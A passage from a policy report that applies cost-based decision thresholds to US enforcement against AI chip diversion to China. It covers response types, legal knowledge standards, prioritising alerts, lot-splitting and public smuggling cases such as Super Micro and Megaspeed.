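A lower preventable share, *r*, would instead raise the thresholds. It multiplies the harm, so a tenfold error in *r* has the same effect as a tenfold error in *L*. A value of 0.5 may be realistic if the chips are still in a warehouse or if the inspection stops further shipments to the same smuggler. It is probably too high if the chips are already running in a private data center in China, where no American inspector can reach them. With *r* at 0.1, the thresholds for the four fleets become 95%, 44%, 26% and 25%. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective at detecting violations, but detection alone doesn't recover any chips. An agency could improve its estimate of *r* by recording, for each confirmed diversion, where the chips were when it responded and what it stopped.

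### Weighing security against trade

To use the formula, officials need to agree only on the ratios between costs. Elkan notes that costs do not have to be monetary, and that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision. This responds to the objection that national security and lost rent have no common unit and so cannot be meaningfully added.

A threshold is itself a statement about such a ratio. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, explain this with a man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy. If he would accept one at a 20% risk of cancer but not below, he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. For chips, the corresponding ratio is

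(1 − *p*\*) / *p*\* = (*rL* − *k*) / (*k* + *W*).

A threshold of 6.25% implies that failing to respond to a real diversion is 15 times as bad as responding to a false alert. At 1% the ratio is 99, and at 44% it is about 1.3. Officials who refuse to assign a dollar value to security can still discuss whether 15 is reasonable and notice if they have used very different ratios for two similar operators.

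Vickers and colleagues also show how to proceed if people disagree about the ratio. They multiply the number of false positives by the odds at the threshold, then subtract the result from the number of true positives. In their data on 740 men who had biopsies, at every threshold from 10% to 40%, the range they considered likely, a statistical model gave better results than biopsying everyone or no one. Doctors could therefore adopt the model without agreeing on a single threshold.

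The same method can be applied to the first section's example, in which 585 alerts included 90 real diversions and 495 false alarms. At a threshold of 6.25%, each false alarm counts as one-fifteenth of a diversion, so acting on every alert is worth as much as catching 90 − 495/15 = 57 diversions with no false alarms. At 20%, the value is 90 − 495/4, or about −34, so ignoring every alert would be better. Acting on every alert and ignoring them all are equally good at a threshold of about 15%. Officials who preferred thresholds of 5% and 12% could therefore disagree about how much a false alarm should count and still agree to act on every alert.

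Another option is to work backward from the decision to the harm that would justify it. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes how US agencies do this when they cannot put a value on a rule's benefits. Under 2003 guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, they should ask how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office replaced this guidance in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025.

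The Department of Homeland Security calculated how often an attack like the Oklahoma City bombing would have to happen to justify the cost of a proposed program to control ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that bombers have used. RAND applied a similar analysis to a rule on travel documents at land borders, because the available data could not support an ordinary cost-benefit comparison.

For a chip alert, the harm that would just justify a response is

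*L* = (*k* + (1 − *p*)*W*) / (*pr*).

At a diversion probability of 15%, this gives the following values for the four fleets.

| Chips | Harm needed per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| 8 | $115,500 |
| 64 | $24,400 |
| 2,000 | $11,750 |
| 50,000 | $11,350 |

To justify escalating an alert about 2,000 chips, officials only have to decide that the harm per chip is more than $11,750. Nearly all the earlier estimates are above that, so officials do not need to settle whether the harm is $30,000 or $300,000. To justify escalating an alert about eight chips, they would have to believe one of the higher estimates.

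The National Academies observe that break-even analysis does not show how costs and benefits are distributed. This matters here because most wrong flags burden a foreign operator, while the United States gets the security. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* criticizes the department's version for relying on implicit assumptions. In the chip formula, the most important of these is probably *r*, the preventable share of the harm, because a small *r* can make a response wasteful even if the harm is enormous.

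### Acting on a probability nobody knows well

The diversion probability is at least as uncertain as the harm, because nobody knows the base rate or the false-alarm rate. Höppner and colleagues stress that comparing a probability with a threshold requires the probability to be calibrated. About one in ten of the alerts that an analyst rates at 10% should turn out to be real, so a score that only ranks alerts by suspicion is not enough.

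Such a score can still be useful. Elkan reports that one common type of statistical classifier tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually ranks cases correctly. He suggests using past results to find the score that corresponds to the desired threshold. If an agency's records showed that alerts scoring above 70 were real about 6% of the time, it could use 70 as its cutoff even if the scores were meaningless as percentages. To do this, the agency needs to know how past alerts turned out, including some low-scoring alerts that it chose at random to investigate. Otherwise it won't learn how many diversions it is dismissing.

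Elkan also proves a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes. The analyst multiplies the old odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old base-rate odds. The illustrative 15% alert has odds of 90 to 495, or 0.18. If the base rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, the odds fall to about 0.018 and the probability to 1.8%. The correction assumes that guilty and innocent fleets each look the same as they did before. Smugglers who learn what triggers an alert will make that assumption less reliable.

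The agency can decide even when it is uncertain about *p*, because expected cost depends only on the average value of *p*. Suppose an alert about 2,000 chips is equally likely to come from either of two kinds of operator. Such alerts are real 15% of the time for one kind and 2% for the other. The average is 8.5%, above the 6.5% threshold, so the expected cost of responding is about $650,000 lower than that of ignoring the alert.

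It would do better still to find out which kind of operator it is dealing with before responding. Responding only in the 15% case would yield about $1.37 million on average, so that information is worth up to roughly $710,000, less any harm from the delay. If the whole plausible range for *p* is on one side of the threshold, more research into *p* has no value for this decision. If the range includes the threshold, a cheap check is usually the best next step.

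### Tiny chances of vast harm

A high enough estimate of harm can justify almost any response. Suppose an official estimates the expected harm from China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents at $10 trillion, perhaps because of a small chance of catastrophe. A 2,000-chip fleet's proportional share is $10 billion, and the threshold falls to 0.04%. That is well below the illustrative base rate of 1%, so the agency could justify freezing every operator of that size without any alert.

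Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defines it as always preferring a tiny chance of a sufficiently large gain to a certain, finite gain. He considers this a serious problem for expected-value reasoning and argues for a more moderate theory. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues for accepting this preference even though it seems wrong.

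*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or inconsistent rankings. A reckless theory recommends bets at arbitrarily long odds if the possible gain is large enough. A timid theory passes up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory with inconsistent rankings places A above B and B above C without placing A above C.

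Most chip alerts do not raise this problem. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, which describes a well-known version of it, notes that people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes case, although it also requires a very small probability. A 10% chance of losing 50,000 chips is an ordinary serious risk. The more likely danger is that an agency will habitually look only at the worst case. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* argues that American officials showed this "probability neglect" after the September 2001 attacks, and finds that the resulting increase in spending was excessive.

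An agency can still protect itself by capping *L*, but the form of the cap matters. Capping the total makes the agency less willing to escalate alerts about the largest fleets. If it never counts more than $1 billion of harm, the threshold for 50,000 chips rises from 6.3% to 9.1%, and the threshold for 200,000 chips reaches 29%, because the cost of a wrong flag keeps growing after the counted harm reaches the cap. Ignoring every alert below a minimum probability, say 1%, would miss real diversions. Five hundred alerts at 0.9% each would contain four or five, and the agency would pursue none of them.

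A cap on harm per chip avoids both problems. It is reasonable to base the cap on the cost of undoing the harm, since a loss the United States could reverse for a given sum should not count for more than that sum. The earlier estimate for restoring the American lead in compute was $89 million for 758 chips, or about $117,000 each. At that cap, the threshold for 2,000 chips cannot fall below about 1.7%. This reasoning applies only to harm that extra American chips would offset. If officials have specific evidence that a fleet is going to a weapons program, they should estimate that harm separately, without the cap.

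## Matching the threshold to the response

An alert needs several thresholds because the break-even probability depends on how the agency plans to respond. Freezing an operator's chips is far more burdensome than sending an email, which prevents little, but it may prevent more. The agency could therefore be right to question an operator over a 1% chance of diversion but wrong to freeze the same chips over a 20% chance.

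### What each response can establish

The 2026 IAPS study by Avellar and Grunewald covers most of the checks an agency could use. It rates how effective and intrusive each one is, but the ratings are based on judgment rather than tests. It does not rate queries, shipment holds or penalties, so those rows of the table are rough estimates.

| Response | Main cost | Intrusiveness | What it can establish |
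|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | Almost nothing | None | A working chip is near its authorized site |
| Query the operator | Staff time on both sides | Low | The operator has an explanation, and perhaps records to support it |
| Remote video | An auditor's time | Moderate | The racks and serial numbers look right |
| Return of sampled chips | Shipping, and staff to examine the chips | Moderate | Those chips were within a day or two's reach |
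| On-site inspection | Travel and labor | High | Which chips are present and working |
| Shipment hold | Delayed orders | Low on site, high commercially | Nothing about chips already delivered |
| Formal penalty | Investigators and lawyers | Highest | Nothing new, since it relies on evidence already gathered |

Repeating a location check costs almost nothing once the system exists. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A fast, correctly signed reply can close the alert.

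A query is useful mainly for the records that come with the answer. A repair ticket dated before the alert is much better evidence than an assurance, because an operator can give an assurance honestly and still be wrong. Nvidia's past assurances about diversion have this weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* notes that Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through intermediaries. A supplier that cannot see the final customer might give the same assurance whether or not anyone had diverted the chips, so its assurance should barely change *p*.

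Remote video lets an auditor see the racks without traveling. The study describes fixed cameras and live walkthroughs, in which the operator's staff carry a camera. A walkthrough suits a sudden alert better because the operator must install fixed cameras in advance. The main danger is an AI-generated feed, so the auditor should ask the staff to do unpredictable things, such as open a particular server or hold up a code.

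In a return request, the agency names chips by serial number and gives the operator 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Unlike a location check, a return request works on a chip that has no power, so it suits silent chips well. If all the silent chips are gone, requesting two or three of them is enough to reveal the problem. Return requests are less efficient for searching a whole fleet. If 10% of a large fleet is missing, the agency has to request 22 random chips for a 90% chance of naming at least one missing chip.

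Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small, because data centers already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. That is a fair argument for occasional random requests to large fleets. But an operator with 64 chips would normally replace one every three or four years, and would notice losing three at once. The agency could lend the operator replacements from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. The agency would also need trained staff at the receiving office, because a smuggler could put the right serial number on the wrong chip.

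An on-site inspection is the strongest check if the inspectors know which chips should be there. They should read the equipment's labels and also confirm that it works, since a staged inspection like the one alleged in the Super Micro case can include dummy servers. A cryptographic reply from a chip they have seen switched on is even better.

Finding no chips at a site does not show where they went. According to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), an unnamed official said police found racks at the subsidiary that nobody seemed to have unpacked, but no AI chips. This suggests that nobody installed chips there. The official also claimed that many chips went to China, but that claim needs other evidence.

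A shipment hold protects only chips that the operator has not yet received. Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024) describes several notices that BIS already has for this purpose. Some warn an exporter about a customer and leave the decision to the exporter, while an "is informed" letter imposes a license requirement. A Project Guardian request is already a light form of hold, because the exporter should deny or at least suspend a suspicious order and call a BIS agent, according to JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk*.

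### A threshold for each response

The query is the simplest to price. Suppose that it costs the agency $500 and an innocent operator $1,000, about ten hours of staff time, and that it averts 10% of the harm if the diversion is real. The harm is $30,000 per chip, as before. For eight chips, the threshold is

(500 + 1,000) / (0.1 × 8 × 30,000 + 1,000) = 6%.

For 64 chips, the threshold is about 0.8%. If the operator needed 40 hours to answer instead of ten, the thresholds would rise to 16% and 2.3%, so it is worth the effort to draft a short question.

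The table adds illustrative values for the other responses. A hold on new shipments is assumed to cover an order as large as the existing fleet and to last 30 days.

| Response | *k* | *W* | *r* | 8 chips | 64 chips | 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | $500 | $1,000 | 0.1 | 6% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Remote video | $2,000 | $3,000 | 0.2 | 10% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Return of sampled chips | $3,000 | $5,000 | 0.25 | 12% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
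| Inspection, chips still running | $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.4 | 28% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Hold and inspect, chips idle | $20,000 | $50,000 + $1,000 per chip | 0.5 | 44% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Hold on new shipments | $1,000 | $20,000 + $2,800 per chip | 0.7 | 21% | 13% | 12% |

Fleet size matters most for responses that don't disrupt the operator's business. As a fleet grows from 8 to 2,000 chips, the threshold for a query falls by a factor of about 240, while the threshold for a shipment hold falls by less than half. An agency should question a large operator on almost any suspicion, but it needs fairly good evidence to delay that operator's orders.

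Passing a threshold means only that the response is better than doing nothing. A cheaper response may be better still, so the agency should also compare the two directly. The costlier one is worthwhile when

*p* > (Δ*k* + Δ*W*) / (Δ*r* × *L* + Δ*W*),

where Δ is the difference between the two responses. Freezing 64 chips during an inspection, instead of letting them run, adds $104,000 to the cost of a wrong flag and prevents another $192,000 of harm. It is worthwhile only when *p* is above 35%, although holding and inspecting beats doing nothing from 12.5%. The corresponding figures are 67% for 8 chips and 25% for 2,000. Inspectors should therefore usually leave the chips running unless they have strong evidence or expect someone to move them.

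### When a question warns the smuggler

A query can do harm by giving a guilty operator time to move the chips, forge records or prepare for a visit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the query ruins an inspection that would have prevented 40% of the harm. The query's preventable share then falls from 0.1 to 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.06, and its threshold rises to about 10% for 8 chips and 1.3% for 64. If the chance is 25%, the expected loss cancels the benefit of the query.

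That loss occurs only if the agency would otherwise have inspected. At a 1% probability, it would not send anyone to look at 64 chips, so a warning might harm only a later investigation. The risk matters much more at 10% or 15%, where a surprise inspection is a realistic alternative.

An agency can also request records from a supplier before contacting the buyer. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, and in May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*. The following month, US agents and Singaporean officers made an in-person check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises companies to expect that the government may review a buyer's transactions through a supplier's files before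 contacting the buyer. The supplier can still reveal the suspicion to the buyer by refusing its next order. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in the same month as the check, though the public account does not show which came first.

Routine requests are another way to hide a suspicion. If operators regularly receive random requests to return chips, a request for three chips that have stopped reporting will look like any other. Even an operator who guesses the reason has only a day or two to react.

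### Following one silent-chip alert

Suppose an operator's entire fleet of 64 H100s goes silent, and an analyst puts the diversion probability at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. After each answer, the analyst multiplies the odds by

chance of this answer if the chips were diverted / chance of this answer if they were not.

The chances in the table are invented, but the method is the same for real ones.

| Step | Answer | Chance if diverted | Chance if innocent | *p* afterward |
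|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | All 64 chips go silent | | | 5% |
| Repeat the check for three days | Still silent | 95% | 40% | 11% |
| Query the operator | Blames a firewall, sends no records | 60% | 40% | 16% |
| Ask for a video walkthrough | Postpones it | 50% | 10% | 48% |

At 5%, an inspection would be slightly better than doing nothing, but waiting three days is better still, because 60% of innocent operators will have fixed the fault by then and the repeated checks cost almost nothing. If the chips had responded correctly, *p* would have fallen to about 0.4%, below the threshold for even a query, and the analyst could have closed the alert.

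The firewall explanation raises the probability of diversion only slightly, since many innocent operators would also reply without sending records. At 16%, *p* is above the 13% threshold for delaying the operator's next shipment but below the 35% threshold for freezing the installed chips, so the agency should only delay the shipment.

The postponed video raises *p* to 48%, so the agency should now inspect at once and keep the chips idle and in place during the inspection. The operator is still slightly more likely to be innocent than not, and the inspectors should treat it accordingly.

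The operator might instead have shown every server with the right serial numbers. If 85% of innocent operators could do that on request and 10% of guilty ones could fake it, *p* would fall from 16% to about 2%. That is too low to justify an inspection but just high enough to justify asking for the return of two or three chips.

These chances depend on the earlier answers. A smuggler who has a firewall story ready has probably also thought about a video call, so a convincing fake is more likely after a smooth reply than before it. An analyst who treats every reassuring answer as independent will clear a well-prepared smuggler too easily.

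### When waiting costs more than acting

Once *p* is high enough to justify an inspection, more evidence can only save the agency from making a needless one. Even perfect evidence is worth no more than (1 − *p*)(*k* + *W*). Against that, each week of delay loses a share *d* of the harm the inspection would have prevented, if the chips really are gone. The longest wait that could pay, in weeks, is therefore

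(1 − *p*)(*k* + *W*) / (*p* × *d* × *rL*).

If harm falls fivefold a year, as it might in competition over frontier models, *d* is about 3%. For the 64 chips, with *p* at 16%, perfect evidence would save about $25,000 and each week of delay would cost about $3,700. The agency should therefore wait no more than seven weeks for perfect evidence, and less for evidence that is only suggestive. After the operator postpones the video and *p* reaches 48%, the limit drops to about ten days.

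For 2,000 chips at 16%, the limit is only a day and a half, because a week's delay costs about $115,000 and the possible saving is still $25,000.

Fleet size also determines whether the video is worth requesting. With 64 chips, a convincing video would make an inspection unnecessary, and the chance of that is worth about $9,700. The video costs about $5,500, including the operator's time and two days of delay, so the agency should request it. With 2,000 chips, the agency should send inspectors without requesting a video. It would still want to inspect after a convincing one, because 2% is far above the 0.1% threshold.

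These limits are about eight times longer if a chip does constant harm over a five-year life. They are much shorter if the chips may soon leave the inspectors' reach. If there is a 20% chance each week that stolen chips in a local warehouse will cross a border, the agency can wait only about a week for evidence on the 64-chip fleet.

At least four months passed between the opening of the Megaspeed inquiry and the request for Nvidia's records. At the fivefold rate, a diverted fleet does about 42% of its lifetime harm in its first four months. The delay may still have been sensible, because a quiet investigation can expose a network that would disperse after an early inspection. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings. The published timeline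 does not include what investigators learned in those months, so it is not enough to judge whether they waited too long.

### Suspicion is not legal knowledge

Crossing the threshold for a query does not prove guilt. When the probability of smuggling is 0.8%, an agency would question more than 120 lawful operators for every smuggler, and it would still be right to do so. Legal liability often depends instead on what a company knew.

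In the export regulations, BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something exists or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning others. The phrase has been in the regulations since 1996, and NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog explains that it targets willful blindness. The definition gives no percentage. In 2004 BIS proposed to replace "high probability" and add a "reasonable person" standard, but the current definition still contains the original phrase.

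BIS has been relying more on the high-probability standard. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024) describes a $5.8 million settlement in which the agency emphasized it. Another settlement depended on what an exporter had reason to know, not only on what it actually knew, according to *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog. The standard also applies to the November 2026 rule on remote access, whose license requirement depends on an exporter's "knowledge" (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026), so an exporter cannot avoid that requirement by waiting for proof.

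An exporter that calculates *p* therefore creates evidence of what it knew. If it records a 70% probability for an alert and ships the next order anyway, prosecutors will probably quote that record. Refusing to make an estimate is no safer, because deliberate avoidance also counts as knowledge. The sensible course is to record the estimate, the evidence behind it and what the company did next.

Knowledge also restricts what a company may do with chips it has already sold. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that under General Prohibition 10, nobody may sell, finance, store, use or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. An exporter that concludes a batch of chips was probably smuggled may therefore have to stop repairing them. Lichtenbaum adds that BIS officials count some software updates as servicing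 when the chips are restricted Chinese ones, though he finds the legal basis unclear. On that view, an exporter might need permission to update the tracking software on a diverted chip.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS used the same prohibition to warn the aviation industry. It published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of the rules, so that anyone who serviced them had notice. BIS could in principle also publish the serial numbers of missing chips. This would cost little and make the chips harder to resell or maintain, but a mistaken entry could leave a lawful operator with hardware that nobody would buy or service.

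The agency's wording matters for the same reason. In a "red flag" letter, BIS tells an exporter that a violation is highly probable, and ignoring the letter counts against the exporter in any later case, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Issues Guidance Regarding Expectations for Companies and Universities*. BIS should not send such a letter over a 2% suspicion, so it needs a plainer query that asks for information without claiming that a violation is likely.

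An agency also should not use the cost formula to decide on penalties. Suppose a public penalty costs the agency $200,000, prevents 60% of the harm and costs an innocent operator $1 million plus $8,500 per chip (about 90 days' rent). For 2,000 chips, the threshold is 34%, so an agency following the formula would punish some operators that were probably innocent. The formula includes an operator's commercial losses but not the injustice of punishing it for something it didn't do. The agency can use the formula to help decide which cases to investigate, but a penalty has to depend on evidence of a violation.

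### Ranking alerts when staff are short

An agency may have more alerts above the threshold than it can investigate. It should then rank them by net benefit per hour of staff time,

(*prL* − *k* − (1 − *p*)*W*) / *h*,

where *h* is the number of hours the response needs. The table compares three alerts, using the earlier values for holding and inspecting and then the values for an inspection that leaves the chips running. For simplicity, *k* is $20,000 in every case.

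| Alert | Hours | Per hour, chips idle | Per hour, chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 chips, *p* = 30% | 10 | $18,800 | $20,300 |
| 50,000 chips, *p* = 7% | 400 | $14,800 | $105,000 |
| 2,000 chips, *p* = 8% | 60 | $8,200 | $31,500 |

If the agency has to freeze the chips, it should inspect the smallest fleet first, because that fleet is the most likely to involve a violation and takes little more than a day to check. The largest fleet ranks low only because a mistaken freeze would cost its operator $50 million, so it moves up if the chips can keep running. An agency should usually start with the biggest fleets if it can inspect them without interrupting business, and otherwise should often start with the most likely violations.

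The 50,000-chip alert's position in the idle column is also very sensitive to *p*. At 8%, the alert would yield about $34,800 an hour and move to the top of the list. At 6%, a freeze would lose about $2 million in total. No analyst can estimate *p* that precisely, so the agency should spend a few hours on quicker checks before it commits 400 hours to this alert.

Ranking cases by yield per hour can fail when one case takes up most of the available time. Suppose the agency has exactly 400 hours and has to freeze whatever it inspects. If it starts with the 64-chip case, it no longer has time for the 50,000-chip case, and the two smaller cases together yield about $680,000, compared with $5.9 million from the largest alone. When there are only a few big alerts, officials should compare combinations of cases instead of working down the list.

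Four hundred hours is a week's work for the ten employees the tracking bill is likely to add at BIS, so the agency will have to rely heavily on queries. A one-hour query about 2,000 chips at 8% has an expected net benefit of nearly $480,000, many times the hourly return on any inspection in the table. Most of that benefit depends on someone acting on the answer.

Exporters face the same shortage. Bloomberg Law argues that the legal high-probability test lets companies focus limited compliance staff on the greatest risks, since nobody can investigate every customer fully. A written ranking of alerts would help an exporter show that it postponed one because others were more urgent, rather than because it preferred not to know.

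## Small fleets and diversion in many lots

A higher threshold for small fleets gives smugglers a reason to keep each fleet small. In the earlier example, an agency needed a 12.5% chance of diversion to hold and inspect 64 chips, but only about 6.5% for 2,000. If it applied those thresholds to each alert separately, it could ignore dozens of small diversions that it would have pursued as a single large one.

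### How splitting defeats a threshold

Suppose, for illustration, that a smuggler acquires 2,048 H100s in 32 lots of 64, each through a different company. All the lots go silent, and an analyst gives each a diversion probability of 10%. Every lot is below 12.5%, so the agency holds none of them. If the analyst treated them as one fleet, the threshold would be

(20,000 + 2,098,000) / (30,720,000 + 2,098,000) = 6.5%,

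and 10% would be enough to hold all 2,048 chips.

Holding the lots one by one would lose an expected $850,000 in total, while holding them as one fleet would gain about $1.16 million. The chips and the evidence are the same in both cases. The results differ because the separate calculations include the $70,000 in fixed costs 32 times and the pooled calculation includes it once.

Pooling therefore helps only to the extent that the lots share those costs. If the lots are at 32 addresses, inspectors have to make 32 trips, and the pooled threshold rises to 8.3%. If a wrong flag would also impose a separate fixed cost on each of 32 unrelated companies, the threshold returns to 12.5%.

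Cheaper responses only partly solve the problem. At 10%, a 64-chip lot is well above the thresholds for a query and for an inspection that leaves the chips running. But that inspection would yield only about $4,800 per hour of staff time, less than any of the alerts ranked in the previous section. An agency with few inspectors would probably never reach these lots.

Splitting is an even bigger problem if harm grows faster than fleet size. With an exponent of 1.5, one buyer with all 2,048 chips does 5.7 times as much harm as the 32 separate estimates combined.

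### How large the known cases are

Most public cases involve far more than 64 chips. The largest alleged diversion is in the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

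The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared before the inspectors arrived, which implies that they knew about the visit in advance. A surprise inspection would have been harder to prepare for.

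Megaspeed's purchases were also very large, but nobody has established how many of its chips were diverted. The New York Times put the purchases at roughly $2 billion, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips, or about 60,000 H100-equivalents, into Malaysia in November 2025. Importing chips is not diversion, but Malaysia is investigating whether any left the country again, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US statement on the case in November announced no charges against the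 company, and The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* notes that such investigations can end without charges.

The November 2025 indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia describes much smaller lots. The Edge Singapore reports that the first two shipments took 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two more. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the completed shipments averaged about 63 H100-equivalents each, almost exactly the size of the lots in the example. MLex's *US charges US, Chinese citizens in AI chip scheme* (2025) reports that the defendants allegedly used a front company in Florida and received $3.9 million from China.

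A single server rack can also be a substantial diversion. In The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte says that a rack found in Shanghai went to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample unit. Gigabyte says it had the required permits and an agreement against resale to restricted destinations. The rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 246 H100s. With the earlier illustrative values and the rental price of a B300, the rack's hold-and-inspect threshold is about 6%. This is similar to the threshold for 2,000 H100s, so the rack should not count as a small fleet.

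Other cases fall between these sizes. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces charges against the owner of a technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes a Singaporean charge over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* covers an order for 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* covers the smallest server seizure.

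The chip counts in the table are rough estimates, based on eight chips per server or, where only a dollar value is public, $50,000 per chip.

| Case | Size as charged or reported | Approximate chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | $2 billion of purchases | Number diverted unknown | Under investigation |
| Super Micro | At least $510 million diverted | 10,000 | Charged |
| Singapore | 917 servers | Up to 7,300 | Charged |
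| California | More than $300 million | 6,000 | Charged |
| Order through Thailand | 600 controlled servers | 4,800 | Charged, purchase failed |
| Taiwan | 130 servers | 1,040 | Charged |
| Thailand and Malaysia | 400 A100s | 400 | Charged |
| Malaysian seizure | 30 servers | 240 | Seized |
| Shanghai rack | One rack | 72 | Supplier seeking an explanation |

### What detected cases cannot show

These cases do not show that smugglers prefer large lots. Large diversions leave more evidence and appeal more to prosecutors. Suppose half of all diverted compute moves in small lots, and authorities detect 5% of that compute but 40% of the compute in large lots. Small lots would then make up only 11% of detected compute. The list of known cases could look much the same if smugglers rarely split their purchases.

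Prosecutors add up everything a group allegedly moved, so the total in an indictment doesn't show the size of each lot. A tracking system would raise alerts about separate sites and shipments. The $510 million worth of goods in the Super Micro case could have left in a few shipments or in hundreds. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

These cases are poor evidence of which diversions location checks would catch, because none is reported to have been found by one. According to The Daily Signal, Nvidia and Supermicro reported the 750-server order to law enforcement. A supplier is much more likely to question an order that large than one for eight servers. Financing documents linked the Shanghai rack to its location. Commerce says its "monitoring systems" flagged Megaspeed in 2024, without explaining what they are.

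### Pooling related alerts

The most direct remedy for splitting is to assess related alerts together. Similarly, US banks must add up a person's cash transactions in a day to decide whether they exceed the $10,000 reporting threshold. For chips, an agency could look for four kinds of link between alerts.

| Link | What it can reveal | How it misleads | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One buyer behind several companies | An investor may hold shares in unrelated operators | Tracing ownership abroad |
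| Reseller | Front companies with a common supplier | A popular reseller has many honest customers | Collecting sales records from small firms |
| Address | Shell companies that share premises | Unrelated firms rent space in one building | Keeping site records current |
| Time window | Lots that disappear together | One network fault can silence many fleets | Storing and rechecking old alerts |

The agency can act on a suspected link before proving it. Suppose it holds and inspects one of the 32 lots, at a cost of $20,000 to itself and $114,000 to an innocent operator. At a diversion probability of 10%, this is worthwhile if there is even a 1% chance that a real diversion of that lot means the other 31 are gone too. The calculation optimistically assumes that the inspection would let the agency prevent half the harm from the other lots, but it supports starting with one lot and extending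 the search only if chips are missing. That way, a false link would burden one lawful company instead of 32.

A 1% bar also causes trouble because an analyst could imagine enough of a connection to meet it between almost any two customers of the same reseller. The agency should therefore compare the number of alerts with the number expected by chance. If a reseller has 40 lawful customers and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month, about two alerts a month are normal. Thirty-two in one month would be extraordinary, but 32 in a year would be only slightly unusual, because 24 are expected. A short window makes real clusters easier to recognize, but a patient smuggler can spread diversions over a longer period. The agency should use both a short and a long window, and rule out a common fault, such as a bad firmware update, before it treats a cluster as suspicious.

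Some links deserve much less weight than others. Avellar and Grunewald note that there are only a few major distributors but many small resellers, so two buyers with the same distributor may have nothing else in common. A shared address can also mislead. The Straits Times found that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was not on the tenant list at its listed building and worked from the office of a data-center company there. Pooling by address would connect the two firms, but sharing an office is not evidence that the host diverted anything.

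Pooling also depends on complete sales records. Nvidia told US officials how many chips it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, but the count was 50,000 units too low, according to a Bloomberg finding reported by Stanciuc. An agency relying on that count would have badly underestimated the compute at stake. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chip owners that would ideally cover re-exports, but they doubt that every foreign government would cooperate. Malaysia might cooperate, since The Rakyat Post reports that its trade minister has asked Nvidia to identify its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks.

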